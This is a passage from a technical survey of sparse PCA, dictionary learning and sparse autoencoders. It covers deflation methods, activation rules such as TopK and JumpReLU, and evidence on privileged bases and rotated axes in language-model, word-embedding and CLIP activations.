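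A hard limit t on the L1 norm, as in SCoTLASS, is more delicate because it singles out the pairs only when t equals √2 (about 1.41), the L1 norm of each paired axis. If t is 1.6, any direction in the plane within 8° of a paired axis satisfies the limit and explains just as much variance, so some of the ambiguity remains. If t is 1.2, the first component has to weight one member of a pair more heavily than the other, and four solutions tie, including (0.97, 0.23, 0, 0) and (0.23, 0.97, 0, 0).

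The selection also depends on the data's coordinate system. Replacing the four variables x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ with (x₁ + x₃)/√2, (x₂ + x₄)/√2, (x₁ − x₃)/√2 and (x₂ − x₄)/√2 rotates the coordinate system without changing the observations. The new variables again form two uncorrelated pairs with a correlation of 0.8 within each, so their covariance matrix is identical to the old one, and sparse PCA again chooses the pairs. But in the original variables, the new pairs are exactly the 45° mixtures that it rejected before.

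The L1 term makes the axes unique by adding a preference for sparse loadings, because the covariance matrix contains no evidence for one set of axes over the other. The 2006 method uses the data only through XᵀX, so it does not use the kurtosis that lets varimax recover independent factors from their scores. Preferring sparse loadings is reasonable when each underlying cause affects few of the measured variables. This is often plausible for a questionnaire, because researchers chose the questions, but for a layer of a neural network it amounts to assuming that the neurons are a privileged basis.

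### Other ways to compute sparse components

Alexandre d'Aspremont and colleagues (2007) avoided local optima by changing the unknown. Instead of a vector w they look for a matrix V that stands for wwᵀ, and solve

maximise trace(CV) subject to trace(V) = 1 and Σᵢⱼ |Vᵢⱼ| ≤ s,

where V must be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. The limit follows from sparsity. If w has length one and at most s non-zero entries, its L1 norm is at most √s, and the absolute entries of wwᵀ add up to the square of that norm. A true wwᵀ also has rank one. Dropping this requirement makes the problem convex, so that every local optimum is a global one. This is the semidefinite relaxation of sparse PCA.

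The convex relaxation can still have tied solutions. In the four-variable example with s = 2, the matrices for the two pairs are both optimal, and so is any average of them. The relaxation is also slow to solve, because V has d² entries. *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* (Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) gives the theoretical running time of the best general solvers as d^4.5 or more.

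Daniela Witten and colleagues (2009) apply their penalised matrix decomposition directly to the data matrix X. To find one component, they maximise uᵀXw, where u and w have length at most one and the L1 norm of w is also limited. With w fixed, the best u is Xw scaled to length one. With u fixed, the best w comes from soft-thresholding Xᵀu and rescaling, so each update takes little computation.

The generalised power method of Michel Journée and colleagues (2010) adapts the ordinary power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the covariance matrix until it settles on the first principal component. The sparse version adds a thresholding step to each round, which sets small entries to zero before the next multiplication.

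### Removing one component before finding the next

SCoTLASS constrains each component to be orthogonal to the earlier ones. Many other methods find a single component, remove its contribution from the covariance matrix C, a step called deflation, and run again on the remainder. Hotelling's classical version replaces C by C − (wᵀCw)wwᵀ. If w is an eigenvector, this sets its eigenvalue to zero and leaves the others unchanged. But a sparse component is usually not an eigenvector, and then the remainder may not be a valid covariance matrix.

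Two common alternatives to Hotelling's formula are projection deflation, which removes the direction w from every observation, and Schur complement deflation, which removes everything that the component's scores can predict. If a severe penalty reduces the first component in the four-variable example to variable one alone, these two methods leave different remainders in the first pair.

| Deflation | Variance of variable one | Variance of variable two | Covariance |
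|---|---|---|---|
| Hotelling | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Projection | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Schur complement | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |

Hotelling's remainder cannot be a covariance matrix, because variable one has no variance left but still covaries with variable two. The remainder has a negative eigenvalue of −0.44, and its leading direction within the pair is (0.48, 0.87), which includes variable one again. Projection leaves all of variable two's variance, although the first component already accounts for 64% of it. Schur complement deflation leaves only the other 36%.

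Mackey (2008), in *Deflation Methods for Sparse PCA*, concluded that the standard deflation procedure is seldom appropriate for sparse components. Mackey rewrote the problem so that each round maximises the additional variance, which typically worked better on real datasets. *Multi-Rank Sparse and Functional PCA* (2019) compares the three formulas in the table and finds that only the Schur complement captures each component's own signal without reintroducing it later.

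Kumar and colleagues prove that even a nearly perfect estimate of the first component can leave a second component that is no longer sparse. In their example, the two leading eigenvectors involve only variables one and two. The first has a variance of 1/Δ, and its estimate has three non-zero loadings and a squared correlation of 1 − Δ with the true eigenvector. For Δ = 0.01, the variance is 100 and the estimate misses 1% of it, which leaves a variance of 1, as much as the entire variance of the second eigenvector. After projection, this leftover variance combines with a weaker direction that involves all the other variables. The new leading eigenvector has no zeros, so the sparse second component that a method would look for is no longer there. Kumar and colleagues know of no proof that finding sparse components by deflation works in general.

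### Sparsity after a rotation

"Sparse components" can mean two things. In a row-sparse solution, all k components use the same small set of variables, so many rows of W are entirely zero. Rotation mixes the columns of W but leaves those rows at zero, so row sparsity helps determine which variables matter and which space the components span, but it cannot determine the axes. In a column-sparse solution, there is a set of axes in which each component uses only a few variables of its own. The top plane of the four-variable example involves all four variables, so it has no zero rows, but it is column-sparse because the paired axes span it.

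Chen and Rohe (2023), in *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, designed a method for column sparsity, which they call sparse component analysis. It solves

minimise ‖X − ZBYᵀ‖ subject to ZᵀZ = I, YᵀY = I and ‖Y‖₁ ≤ γ.

The matrix Y contains the sparse components and Z the normalised scores. In the singular value decomposition, the middle matrix is diagonal, which pairs each component with one column of scores. Chen and Rohe let the middle matrix, B, be any k × k matrix, so Y and Z can be rotated separately and B adjusted to compensate. The algorithm starts from PCA and alternates between updating Z and Y. To update Y, it finds the best solution without a sparsity limit, rotates it with varimax and then soft-thresholds the result. It estimates all the components together, so it needs no deflation.

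Chen and Rohe tested sparse component analysis on simulated tables with 100 rows, 100 columns and 16 components. With the same L1 norm for every method, Zou and colleagues' 2006 algorithm explained less than half as much variance as ordinary PCA, while sparse component analysis came closest to PCA of all the sparse methods. Sparse component analysis took 0.96 seconds to find 16 components, compared with 56.3 seconds for the 2006 algorithm and 0.19 seconds for the power method, which ran in different software. The test suits sparse component analysis because Chen and Rohe mixed the sparse components with a random rotation when they generated the data. The ordinary principal components are then not sparse, so a method that approximates them with few loadings loses a lot of variance.

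A second comparison is harder to explain in this way. Chen and Rohe simulated networks of 900 nodes in four communities and scored each method on the objective of Witten and colleagues. With a loose sparsity limit (γ = 66), sparse component analysis scored 2,784 and the algorithm of Witten and colleagues scored only 1,424, probably because it had stopped at a local optimum. With a strict limit (γ = 18), sparse component analysis scored 191 and the other algorithm 545. The advantage on this objective therefore depends on how strict the limit is, although sparse component analysis assigned nodes to communities more accurately overall.

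Five of the nine components found in gene-expression data from 8,451 human pancreatic cells consisted of a single gene. One of these genes, SST, identifies the pancreas's delta cells. The largest component had 61 of the 17,499 genes.

### Choosing the penalty and the number of components

There is no generally accepted rule for choosing the penalty. Zou and colleagues complain that SCoTLASS offers little guidance on choosing t. For the pit props data, they plotted each component's explained variance against λ₁ⱼ and chose values between 0.06 and 0.5 that kept the variance close to that of ordinary PCA. They advise giving variance priority over sparsity, but they do not say how much variance an analyst may give up.

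Chen and Rohe propose a default of γ = √(dk), where the possible values run from k to k√d. They also describe a cross-validation procedure:

1. Divide the entries of X at random into ten groups.
2. Set the entries in one group to zero and fit the model to the resulting table.
3. Measure how well the fitted table predicts the original entries.
4. Repeat for the other groups and choose the settings with the smallest average error.

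For the pancreatic cells, however, they wanted particularly sparse components and set γ to log(dk), about 12, rather than the default of about 397. Cross-validation can guard against a penalty that damages prediction and can help to choose k, which the method otherwise takes as known, but it cannot check the choice of axes. In the four-variable example, projecting the data onto the top plane gives the same predictions whatever the axes within it, so the pairs and the mixtures have the same error on held-out entries.

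### More variables than observations

Sparsity has another use when data are scarce. Iain Johnstone and Arthur Lu (2009) showed that ordinary PCA can fail, even with unlimited data, if the number of variables d grows in proportion to the number of observations n. The usual setting is the spiked model, in which the covariance matrix is I + θvvᵀ. Every direction has variance 1 except v, which has variance 1 + θ. If d/n approaches c, the squared cosine of the angle between v and the first sample component approaches

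(1 − c/θ²) / (1 + c/θ)

when θ is above √c, and zero otherwise. With as many variables as observations (c = 1) and θ = 2, it is 0.5, so the estimate is off by 45°. With θ = 1 the estimate contains no information about v.

If v has only s non-zero entries, far fewer observations can suffice. Johnstone and Lu proposed keeping the variables with the largest sample variances and running PCA on those. Arash Amini and Martin Wainwright (2009) proved that in the spiked model this method finds the right variables once n is of order s² log d. An exhaustive search over all sets of s variables needs only about s log d observations, but takes far too long. For d = 10,000 and s = 20, ignoring constants, the exhaustive search needs about 184 observations and Johnstone and Lu's method about 3,684. Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet (2013) gave evidence that no fast algorithm can succeed with as few observations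 as the exhaustive search. They showed that such an algorithm would also solve the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of fully connected nodes in a random graph. Most researchers believe that problem is hard.

These results matter for gene expression, where samples are few, but less for neural networks because activations are plentiful. In the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied, d/n was practically zero.

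The spiked model also assumes that all directions other than v have equal variance. Kumar and colleagues assume only that the leading eigenvector is sparse and that every other eigenvalue is at most 90% of the largest. Several fast methods can then fail. For example, suppose v spreads a variance of 1 evenly over ten variables, giving each 0.1, while ten unrelated variables have a variance of 0.9 each. Selecting variables by their variance will pick the ten unrelated ones. Kumar and colleagues give similar counterexamples for thresholding the covariance matrix and for grouping variables by correlation.

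Kumar and colleagues' own algorithm is a variant of the power method. It starts from each of the d variables in turn, multiplies by a covariance matrix computed from a fresh batch of data, keeps the r largest entries and repeats. It then returns the candidate with the highest variance. At least one starting point works because the largest entry of v must be at least 1/√s. With r of order s² and roughly s² log s log d observations, the result has, with high probability, a squared correlation of at least 0.9 with v. The running time is proportional to nd². In their main experiments they reused all the data in every round, which the proof does not cover.

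The guarantee for a single component requires a gap between the first two eigenvalues, and the four-variable example has no such gap. Kumar and colleagues also treat the case in which the k leading eigenvectors share a small set of variables and only the eigenvalues after the kth have to be smaller. In that case, the algorithm finds one sparse vector close to the space spanned by those k eigenvectors, but the theorem does not determine which one.

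## How are dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders related to sparse PCA?

Dictionary learning grew out of sparse coding, a model from neuroscience that is seven years older than SCoTLASS and ten years older than the sparse PCA of Zou and colleagues. The methods can be arranged by complexity, from PCA to sparse PCA, then to dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions, and finally to autoencoders, but they did not develop in that order. By 2008 researchers had put sparse PCA and dictionary learning into one framework, in which they differ mainly in which factor is sparse.

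### Sparse coding

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tried to explain why simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to edges at a particular position, orientation and scale. PCA does not explain this, because its components on 8 × 8 patches of natural photographs spread over the whole patch, and most do not resemble any known cell's receptive field. PCA uses only pairwise correlations, which cannot describe lines and edges, so it returns identical-looking components for images in which the spatial frequencies have their natural strengths but random phases.

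Olshausen and Field assumed instead that a few elements out of a large set are enough to describe any one image. If x is a patch, W the matrix of atoms and z the code, their method minimises

‖x − Wz‖² + λ Σⱼ S(zⱼ/σ),

where σ is a constant and S is a function that makes it costly to spread activity over many entries. They tried three forms of S, one of them the absolute value, and got similar results. For each patch, the algorithm finds the best code for the current atoms. After every 100 patches it adjusts the atoms slightly to reduce the average error. After about 400,000 patches, most of the 192 atoms were localised, oriented patterns much like the receptive fields of simple cells.

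Training raised the kurtosis of the codes from 7 to 20. It was already well above a Gaussian's before training, when the atoms were still random, because the penalty makes codes sparse whatever the atoms are. High kurtosis in the codes is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary is right.

The patches had 256 pixels, so a dictionary of 192 atoms was not overcomplete, but the method allowed more atoms than dimensions. Olshausen and Field studied that case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997).

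### One factorisation, two places for the penalty

*Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (Bach, Mairal and Ponce, 2008) describes dictionary learning as approximating a data matrix X by ZWᵀ, where Z holds the sparse codes and W holds the atoms. The paper points out that if the atoms are sparse instead, the problem is exactly sparse PCA. Transposing the data gives Xᵀ ≈ WZᵀ, so W takes the place of the codes. Sparse PCA is therefore dictionary learning on the transposed data matrix, apart from constraints such as orthogonality.

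Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, solved both problems with one algorithm. They penalise the L1 norm of the codes and require every atom to satisfy

‖wⱼ‖² + γ‖wⱼ‖₁ ≤ 1.

With γ = 0 this is dictionary learning. A positive γ makes the atoms sparse as well, which is their version of sparse PCA.

Moving the sparsity penalty from the loadings to the codes changes how researchers interpret the result. The sparse components of the pit props data were easy to interpret because each involved only a few named measurements. A dictionary atom may involve every neuron in the layer, in which case a list of its entries means little. To interpret the atom, researchers look at the inputs whose codes give it a nonzero coefficient.

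It also changes how many parts are useful. In the example from Shi and colleagues, three unit vectors lie in a plane at 120° to one another. Suppose each activation equals one of these vectors and all three are equally common. The variance is then the same in every direction in the plane, so PCA does not determine which axes to use. Any two perpendicular axes in the plane reproduce the activations exactly, but the average L1 norm of the codes is at least 1.24, whatever the angle of the axes. A dictionary with the three vectors as its atoms fits no better, but it lowers the average to 1, with one non-zero entry per code.

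### The objective and its scaling problem

The usual dictionary-learning problem, in the form that Mairal and colleagues give it, is to

minimise Σᵢ ( ½‖xᵢ − Wzᵢ‖² + λ‖zᵢ‖₁ ) subject to ‖wⱼ‖ ≤ 1 for every atom.

The constraint removes a scaling ambiguity. If an atom becomes ten times longer and its code entries ten times smaller, their product stays the same, but the L1 norm of those entries falls by 90%. Without a limit on the atoms, an algorithm could shrink the penalty almost to nothing without making the codes any sparser. Olshausen and Field dealt with this by adjusting the length of each atom until all code entries had the same variance. An atom and its code entries can also change sign together without changing their product. Many versions rule this out by requiring non-negative codes, which according to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reflects the intuition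 that an atom should only add to a representation. A property that can be positive or negative then needs two atoms.

The number of atoms needs a limit too. If a code reproduces an activation exactly with atoms of length one, the triangle inequality gives

‖xᵢ‖ = ‖Σⱼ zᵢⱼwⱼ‖ ≤ Σⱼ |zᵢⱼ|,

so the L1 norm of the code cannot be smaller than the length of the activation. A dictionary that simply contains every activation, scaled to length one, reaches this minimum with a single non-zero entry per code. Bach and colleagues prove that an L1 penalty leads to such copies of the data when the dictionary may grow without limit. The same happens in an autoencoder. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, note that an infinitely wide one with one active atom per input could reconstruct everything perfectly and still have no structure of interest. Accurate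 reconstruction from sparse codes is therefore not enough to show that a dictionary has found anything.

### Alternating between codes and atoms

The problem is convex in the codes when the atoms are fixed, and in the atoms when the codes are fixed, but not in both together, so most algorithms alternate between the two. K-SVD, which Michal Aharon and colleagues published in 2006, limits L0 directly by using a greedy search to find codes with at most s non-zero entries. It then updates one atom at a time. For each atom, it takes the inputs that use it, subtracts what the other atoms contribute to them, and fits a single direction to the remainder using a singular value decomposition. This resembles clustering. If each input may use only one atom, each atom acts as the centre of a cluster of inputs.

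K-SVD goes through the whole dataset in every round, which is impractical for millions of inputs. The online algorithm of Mairal and colleagues takes them one at a time:

1. Draw an activation x and compute its code z with the atoms fixed.
2. Add zzᵀ to a running k × k matrix G, and xzᵀ to a running d × k matrix H.
3. For each atom in turn, compute u = wⱼ + (hⱼ − Wgⱼ)/Gⱼⱼ, where gⱼ and hⱼ are the jth columns of G and H. If u is longer than one, scale it to length one. The result is the new atom.
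4. Repeat with the next activation.

G and H contain everything the algorithm needs from earlier inputs, so its memory use does not grow with n. Mairal and colleagues prove that the dictionary approaches the set of stationary points, where no small change brings a first-order improvement, but a stationary point may not be the best solution.

Bach and colleagues tried to avoid local optima with a convex version of the problem, much as d'Aspremont and colleagues had done for sparse PCA. They generated noisy data from known dictionaries and measured how much each method reduced the error compared with a singular value decomposition. With 100 data points in 20 dimensions and ten atoms, two of them active per point, the ordinary non-convex method reduced the error by 41%, and the convex method, after a refinement step, by 12%. With 40 atoms in ten dimensions, the convex method was slightly ahead,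 at 9% against 7%. They compared errors rather than atoms because of "identifiability problems" that they had not yet resolved.

### From word vectors to language models

Researchers first applied these methods to word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, turned 300-dimensional embeddings into codes with 3,000 entries, more than 90% of them zero. They added a small penalty on the squared length of the atoms instead of limiting their length. Across four kinds of embedding, the sparse codes scored an average of 4.2 points higher than the original vectors on a set of language tasks.

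*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) explains why this might work. Under its model of how text arises, the vector of an ambiguous word is approximately an average of the vectors its separate senses would have, weighted by how often each sense occurs. These senses cannot be recovered from the vector for "tie" alone, because it has infinitely many decompositions. But all words share one dictionary, so an atom for clothing must also help to describe "trousers" and "blouse", which narrows the choice. Arora and colleagues ran K-SVD with about 2,000 atoms and at most five per word. For "tie" they found atoms for clothing, sports seasons, drawn matches and electrical wiring. The fifth atom was about opera singers, and they report that the last one or two atoms of a word are often mistakes.

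Unlike a word's embedding, its activations depend on the context. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues (2021) learned one dictionary for all twelve layers of BERT. They required non-negative codes and computed them with FISTA, an iterative solver. At the input, one atom responded to several senses of the word "left", but by the fourth layer its strongest activations all came from "left" as the past tense of "leave".

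### Replacing the solver with an encoder

Solving an optimisation problem for every token becomes expensive with billions of tokens. A sparse autoencoder instead trains a small network to produce the code in one step. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, it computes

zᵢ = ReLU(E(xᵢ − b) + c) and x̂ᵢ = Wzᵢ + b.

The encoder consists of a k × d matrix E and a bias c. The decoder W is the dictionary, and b is a second bias that takes the place of subtracting the mean. Gradient descent adjusts all of them together to minimise

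‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² + λ‖zᵢ‖₁,

with atoms of length one.

If the atoms are perpendicular, this encoder can solve the dictionary-learning problem exactly. For non-negative codes and WᵀW = I, the squared error equals ‖Wᵀx − z‖² plus a constant, so each entry of the code has its own separate minimum at

zⱼ = ReLU(wⱼᵀx − λ).

This is an encoder with E = Wᵀ and every entry of c equal to −λ. The atoms of an overcomplete dictionary cannot all be perpendicular, so the best value for one entry of the code depends on the other entries. An iterative solver repeatedly adjusts the entries to account for one another. The SAE takes a single step, which *AbsTopK* (2025) interprets as an approximation to sparse coding with a learned matrix in place of the dictionary. Its codes may therefore be worse than the best ones the dictionary allows.

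Bricken and colleagues call the SAE a "weak dictionary learning algorithm". They chose it after trying several classic methods, partly because it scales to very large datasets. They also worried that an iterative solver might be "too strong" and recover features that the language model cannot access. An SAE's encoder is much like a layer of the model, so it should have similar power. This second reason is plausible, but a weak encoder may also miss some features that the model can use.

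In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with tied weights, meaning that E is always Wᵀ. The SAE then uses the same direction to detect a feature and to represent it, and needs half the memory. Tying the weights did not hurt performance on the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. It did reduce performance somewhat on activations inside the MLP layers, the kind that Bricken and colleagues studied.

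### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU

In the formula for perpendicular atoms, the L1 penalty subtracts λ from every active entry, so the SAE underestimates how strongly features are present. The penalty also controls sparsity only indirectly, since no formula links λ to the resulting L0. Later SAEs avoid both problems by changing the activation rule.

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, where k is the number of active atoms, not the size of the dictionary. It needs no penalty, and the researcher sets L0 directly. JumpReLU gives each atom a threshold θ, sets entries below it to zero and leaves the others unchanged. With perpendicular atoms, each rule exactly solves a sparse coding problem. TopK solves the problem in which a code may have at most k non-zero entries, and JumpReLU solves the one in which each non-zero entry adds a penalty of λ regardless of its size. Keeping an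 entry a reduces the error term by a²/2, which exceeds the penalty if a is above √(2λ).

The table applies the rules to two invented inputs. Before the activation rule, the encoder computes 3.0, 2.0, 0.4, 0.2 and −1.0 for input A, and 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, −0.4 and −0.9 for input B.

| Activation rule | Code for input A | Code for input B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 2.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0 |
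| ReLU, bias lowered by 0.5 | 2.5, 1.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 3.0, 2.0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with θ = 0.5 | 3.0, 2.0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Lowering the bias of a ReLU removes the small entries but also shrinks the large ones. TopK preserves their size but gives every input the same number of atoms, whether or not it contains that many features, much as K-SVD gave "tie" an atom for opera. The BatchTopK variant applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs. With a limit averaging two atoms per input, it would keep the four largest of these ten numbers, three from A and one from B.

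JumpReLU is harder to train because slightly changing a threshold usually doesn't change the loss on a given input, so the gradient is zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, noticed that the average loss over all inputs does change smoothly, since a few inputs always lie close to the threshold. They estimate the gradient from the inputs that fall within a narrow window around the threshold. This also lets them penalise L0 instead of L1, so rescaling the atoms no longer affects the penalty. JumpReLU reconstructed activations from Google's language model Gemma 2 9B at least as well as TopK at the same sparsity, and often slightly better.

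Gao and colleagues used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million atoms on activations from GPT-4. Large SAEs tend to accumulate dead atoms, which never become active. In their experiments, up to 90% of the atoms were dead without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in the largest SAE by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead atoms to reconstruct the remaining error. Still, when they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

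### What happens when the coordinates rotate

Sparse PCA gave different components when the coordinate system of the four-variable example changed. Dictionary learning does not have this problem. Replace every activation xᵢ by Qxᵢ, where Q is an orthogonal d × d matrix. (The matrix R of earlier sections rotated components into one another; Q rotates the coordinates of the layer itself.) If we rotate the atoms too and keep the codes, the error for each activation is

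‖Qxᵢ − (QW)zᵢ‖² = ‖Q(xᵢ − Wzᵢ)‖² = ‖xᵢ − Wzᵢ‖².

Rotating the atoms by Q preserves their lengths, and the penalty stays the same because the codes don't change. Every solution (W, Z) for the original activations therefore corresponds to a solution (QW, Z) for the rotated ones, and multiplying QW by Qᵀ recovers W. Each rotated atom is active on the same inputs as the original, to the same degree. The same argument applies to SAEs if E becomes EQᵀ and b becomes Qb. The encoder then computes EQᵀ(Qxᵢ − Qb) = E(xᵢ − b), so any activation rule returns the same code.

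An L1 penalty on loadings depends on the choice of coordinates, because rotation preserves a vector's squared length but not its L1 norm. This applies to the version of sparse PCA that Mairal and colleagues propose whenever γ is above zero.

Unlike sparse codes, sparse loadings make sense only when the individual coordinates are meaningful. The neurons of an MLP layer may form a privileged basis. For the residual stream, Cunningham and colleagues see little reason to expect features to align with the neuron axes, so it is hard to justify preferring sparse loadings there. If a layer does represent its features by individual neurons, dictionary learning does not use that fact.

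Sparse codes depend instead on what each row of X represents. Averaging the activations of a whole paragraph before learning a dictionary would mix the features of many tokens, and the codes would no longer be sparse. This dependence is less of a worry, because tokens and image patches are units the network itself processes.

Coordinates can still affect an SAE in practice. Gao and colleagues subtract the average of each activation's entries from every entry, which removes a direction that depends on the coordinate system. Bricken and colleagues train with the Adam optimiser, which scales each parameter's step separately, so training on rotated activations may end at a different local optimum. The argument also covers only rotations. Multiplying one coordinate by ten makes errors in it count a hundred times as much, which can change a dictionary just as it can change principal components.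 ICA is also unaffected by this rescaling, because whitening undoes any invertible linear change of coordinates.

The table compares the methods in their usual forms, for activations with d dimensions.

| Method | What is sparse | Maximum number of parts | Perpendicular parts | Do the features change if the coordinates rotate? | How it computes scores or codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Nothing | d | Yes | No | Projection onto the components |
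| Varimax | Scores or loadings, whichever it rotates, but with few exact zeros | d | Not necessarily | Not if it rotates scores; yes if it rotates loadings | Rotation of standardised PCA scores |
| ICA | Nothing by requirement, though sparse sources suit it | d | No | No | Linear map that undoes the mixing |
| Sparse PCA | Loadings | Usually d | In SCoTLASS, but not in most methods | Yes | Usually a projection onto the sparse components |
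| Dictionary learning | Codes | No fixed limit | No | No | Optimisation for each input |
| SAE | Codes | No fixed limit | No | No, apart from effects of preprocessing and training | One linear map and an activation rule |

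## What do sparse and rotated PCA find in neural network activations?

Sparse loadings make more sense for the neurons of an MLP layer, which may form a privileged basis, than for the residual stream of a transformer. The architecture gives the stream no special coordinates, because every layer reads from it and writes to it through matrices. One could rotate the stream and adjust those matrices to match, and the network would still compute the same function.

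### Privileged bases

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested this argument's prediction on trained models. It measured kurtosis across the entries of a single activation vector, rather than across many inputs. If the coordinates have no special role, each feature should point in a random direction. The entries of a random direction in many dimensions look like draws from a Gaussian, so their kurtosis is about 3. A single feature lying exactly on one coordinate of a 1,280-dimensional stream would instead give a kurtosis of about 1,280.

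In a language model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional residual stream, the kurtosis of the activations was far above 3. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with absolute values above 6. Randomly rotating the same activations lowered the kurtosis to almost exactly 3, so the large values belonged to particular coordinates.

The researchers then looked for the cause of the heavy tails. Layer normalisation, which rescales activations, depends slightly on the choice of coordinates, but a version without this dependence produced tails at least as heavy. Rounding errors were another possible cause, but rotating the finished model barely changed its loss. Finally, they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, and its residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the heavy tails reappeared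 in the coordinates the layers used. That left the Adam optimiser as the main suspected cause, because it scales the step for each parameter separately.

Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred coordinates, it stayed near zero, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The experiment used one small model, but only the optimiser differed, so the result is hard to explain another way.

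Training can therefore give the residual stream special coordinates that the network does not need. The existence of a few dozen outliers is not evidence that the other 1,200 or so coordinates are meaningful. Sparse PCA on such a stream would tend to pick out the outlier coordinates because of their large variance, whether or not they correspond to features.

### Sparse loadings on neurons

Apparently, no published study has applied PCA with sparse loadings to the activations of an artificial network, even for MLP neurons, where the case for it is strongest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that PCA and related methods are no longer the predominant way to decompose language models.

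The nearest test comes from neuroscience. In *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity*, Zimnik, An and colleagues tried sparse PCA on recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for targets. A reach has several stages, such as preparing, moving and holding the new posture, and most neurons are active in more than one. The components from sparse PCA still mixed the stages. This is unsurprising, because if most neurons contribute to most stages, the direction for each stage is not sparse. Polysemantic neurons could cause the same difficulty in an MLP layer.

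The evidence on artificial networks comes instead from methods that choose axes by looking at the scores.

### Principal components and rotated word vectors

Ordinary PCA chooses its axes by variance, which is a poor guide to meaning beyond the first few components. An early comparison in 2023 used a 2,048-neuron MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. GPT-4 described each direction based on text that strongly activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the direction's activity on other text. About the first 30 of the 2,048 principal components were highly interpretable, but later ones were not noticeably more interpretable than individual neurons.

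Barez and colleagues report that in a more recent benchmark, PCA did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, at steering models and detecting concepts. It can still beat SAEs in some tests of where a model represents a piece of information. They attribute PCA's weakness to the fact that much of the interesting information depends on context and contributes little to overall variance, and to the possibility that real features overlap rather than being perpendicular.

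Neither result shows whether the trouble lies in the space that PCA finds or only in its axes. Rotation separates the two possibilities because it leaves the space alone. Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, applied varimax and several related criteria to 300-dimensional embeddings of 306,491 words. They scored each dimension as follows:

1. Take the five words with the highest values in the dimension.
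2. Add an intruder, a word from the lower half of this dimension that is in the top 10% of another.
3. Divide the average distance between the intruder and the five words by the average distance among the five.

The further the ratio is above 1, the more clearly the five words belong together. The table gives the averages for embeddings from two standard training methods, skip-gram and GloVe. Parsimax is one of the related rotation criteria. The sparse codes are the 3,000-dimensional ones from Faruqui and colleagues.

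| Word vectors | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.258 | 1.095 |
| Rotated with varimax | 1.477 | 1.289 |
| Rotated with parsimax | 1.596 | 1.261 |
| Sparse codes | 1.089 | 1.050 |

One of the original skip-gram dimensions had the top words "money", "toured", "season", "announced" and "banned". After rotation, one had the more coherent set "twitter", "facebook", "youtube", "myspace" and "internet". Scores on word similarity and analogy tests were identical before and after, as they must be with an orthogonal rotation.

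The ratio is only a proxy for human judgement. It measures whether words are close together in the embedding, and nobody checked whether people could name what the words had in common. Word embeddings are also simpler than activations, because each word has the same vector in every context.

### A test for preferred axes in CLIP

Varimax returns a set of axes for any data, including pure noise. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a test of whether the data has any meaningful axes, and applies it to CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into one shared space. Karl Rohe, one of the paper's authors, showed with Zeng when varimax can recover factors.

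The test works on the left singular vectors of the matrix of image embeddings, where each row describes one image:

1. Drop the first singular vector, which mostly reflects the mean, and keep the next k.
2. Compute a statistic that is sensitive to rotation. One choice is the average absolute excess kurtosis of the columns, and another is the highest value of the varimax criterion over all rotations.
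3. Rotate each row by its own random rotation, which keeps its length but destroys any shared axes, and recompute the statistic.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and compare the original value with the resulting distribution.

Using singular vectors matters because they all have the same scale. Otherwise, a cloud of points that was merely longer in one direction would seem to have preferred axes. Keeping the length of each row matters too, because widely varying lengths can produce high kurtosis by themselves. Suppose half of the rows come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every direction and half from one with standard deviation 3. The kurtosis is then 3 × 41/25 = 4.92 in every direction, although no direction is special. A simple check for kurtosis above 3 would give a false positive, but the test accounts for this because the randomly rotated rows have the same lengths.

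For the images in the ImageNet validation set, both statistics lay well outside the distributions from the rotated rows. As a control, Zhao and colleagues gave CLIP images of white noise, and the p-values were 0.62 for kurtosis and 0.81 for varimax. A second control, using random vectors that had not passed through CLIP, gave 0.55 and 0.60. So CLIP does not impose detectable axes on every input, although the p-value for noise images rose with k and so depends somewhat on the choice of k.

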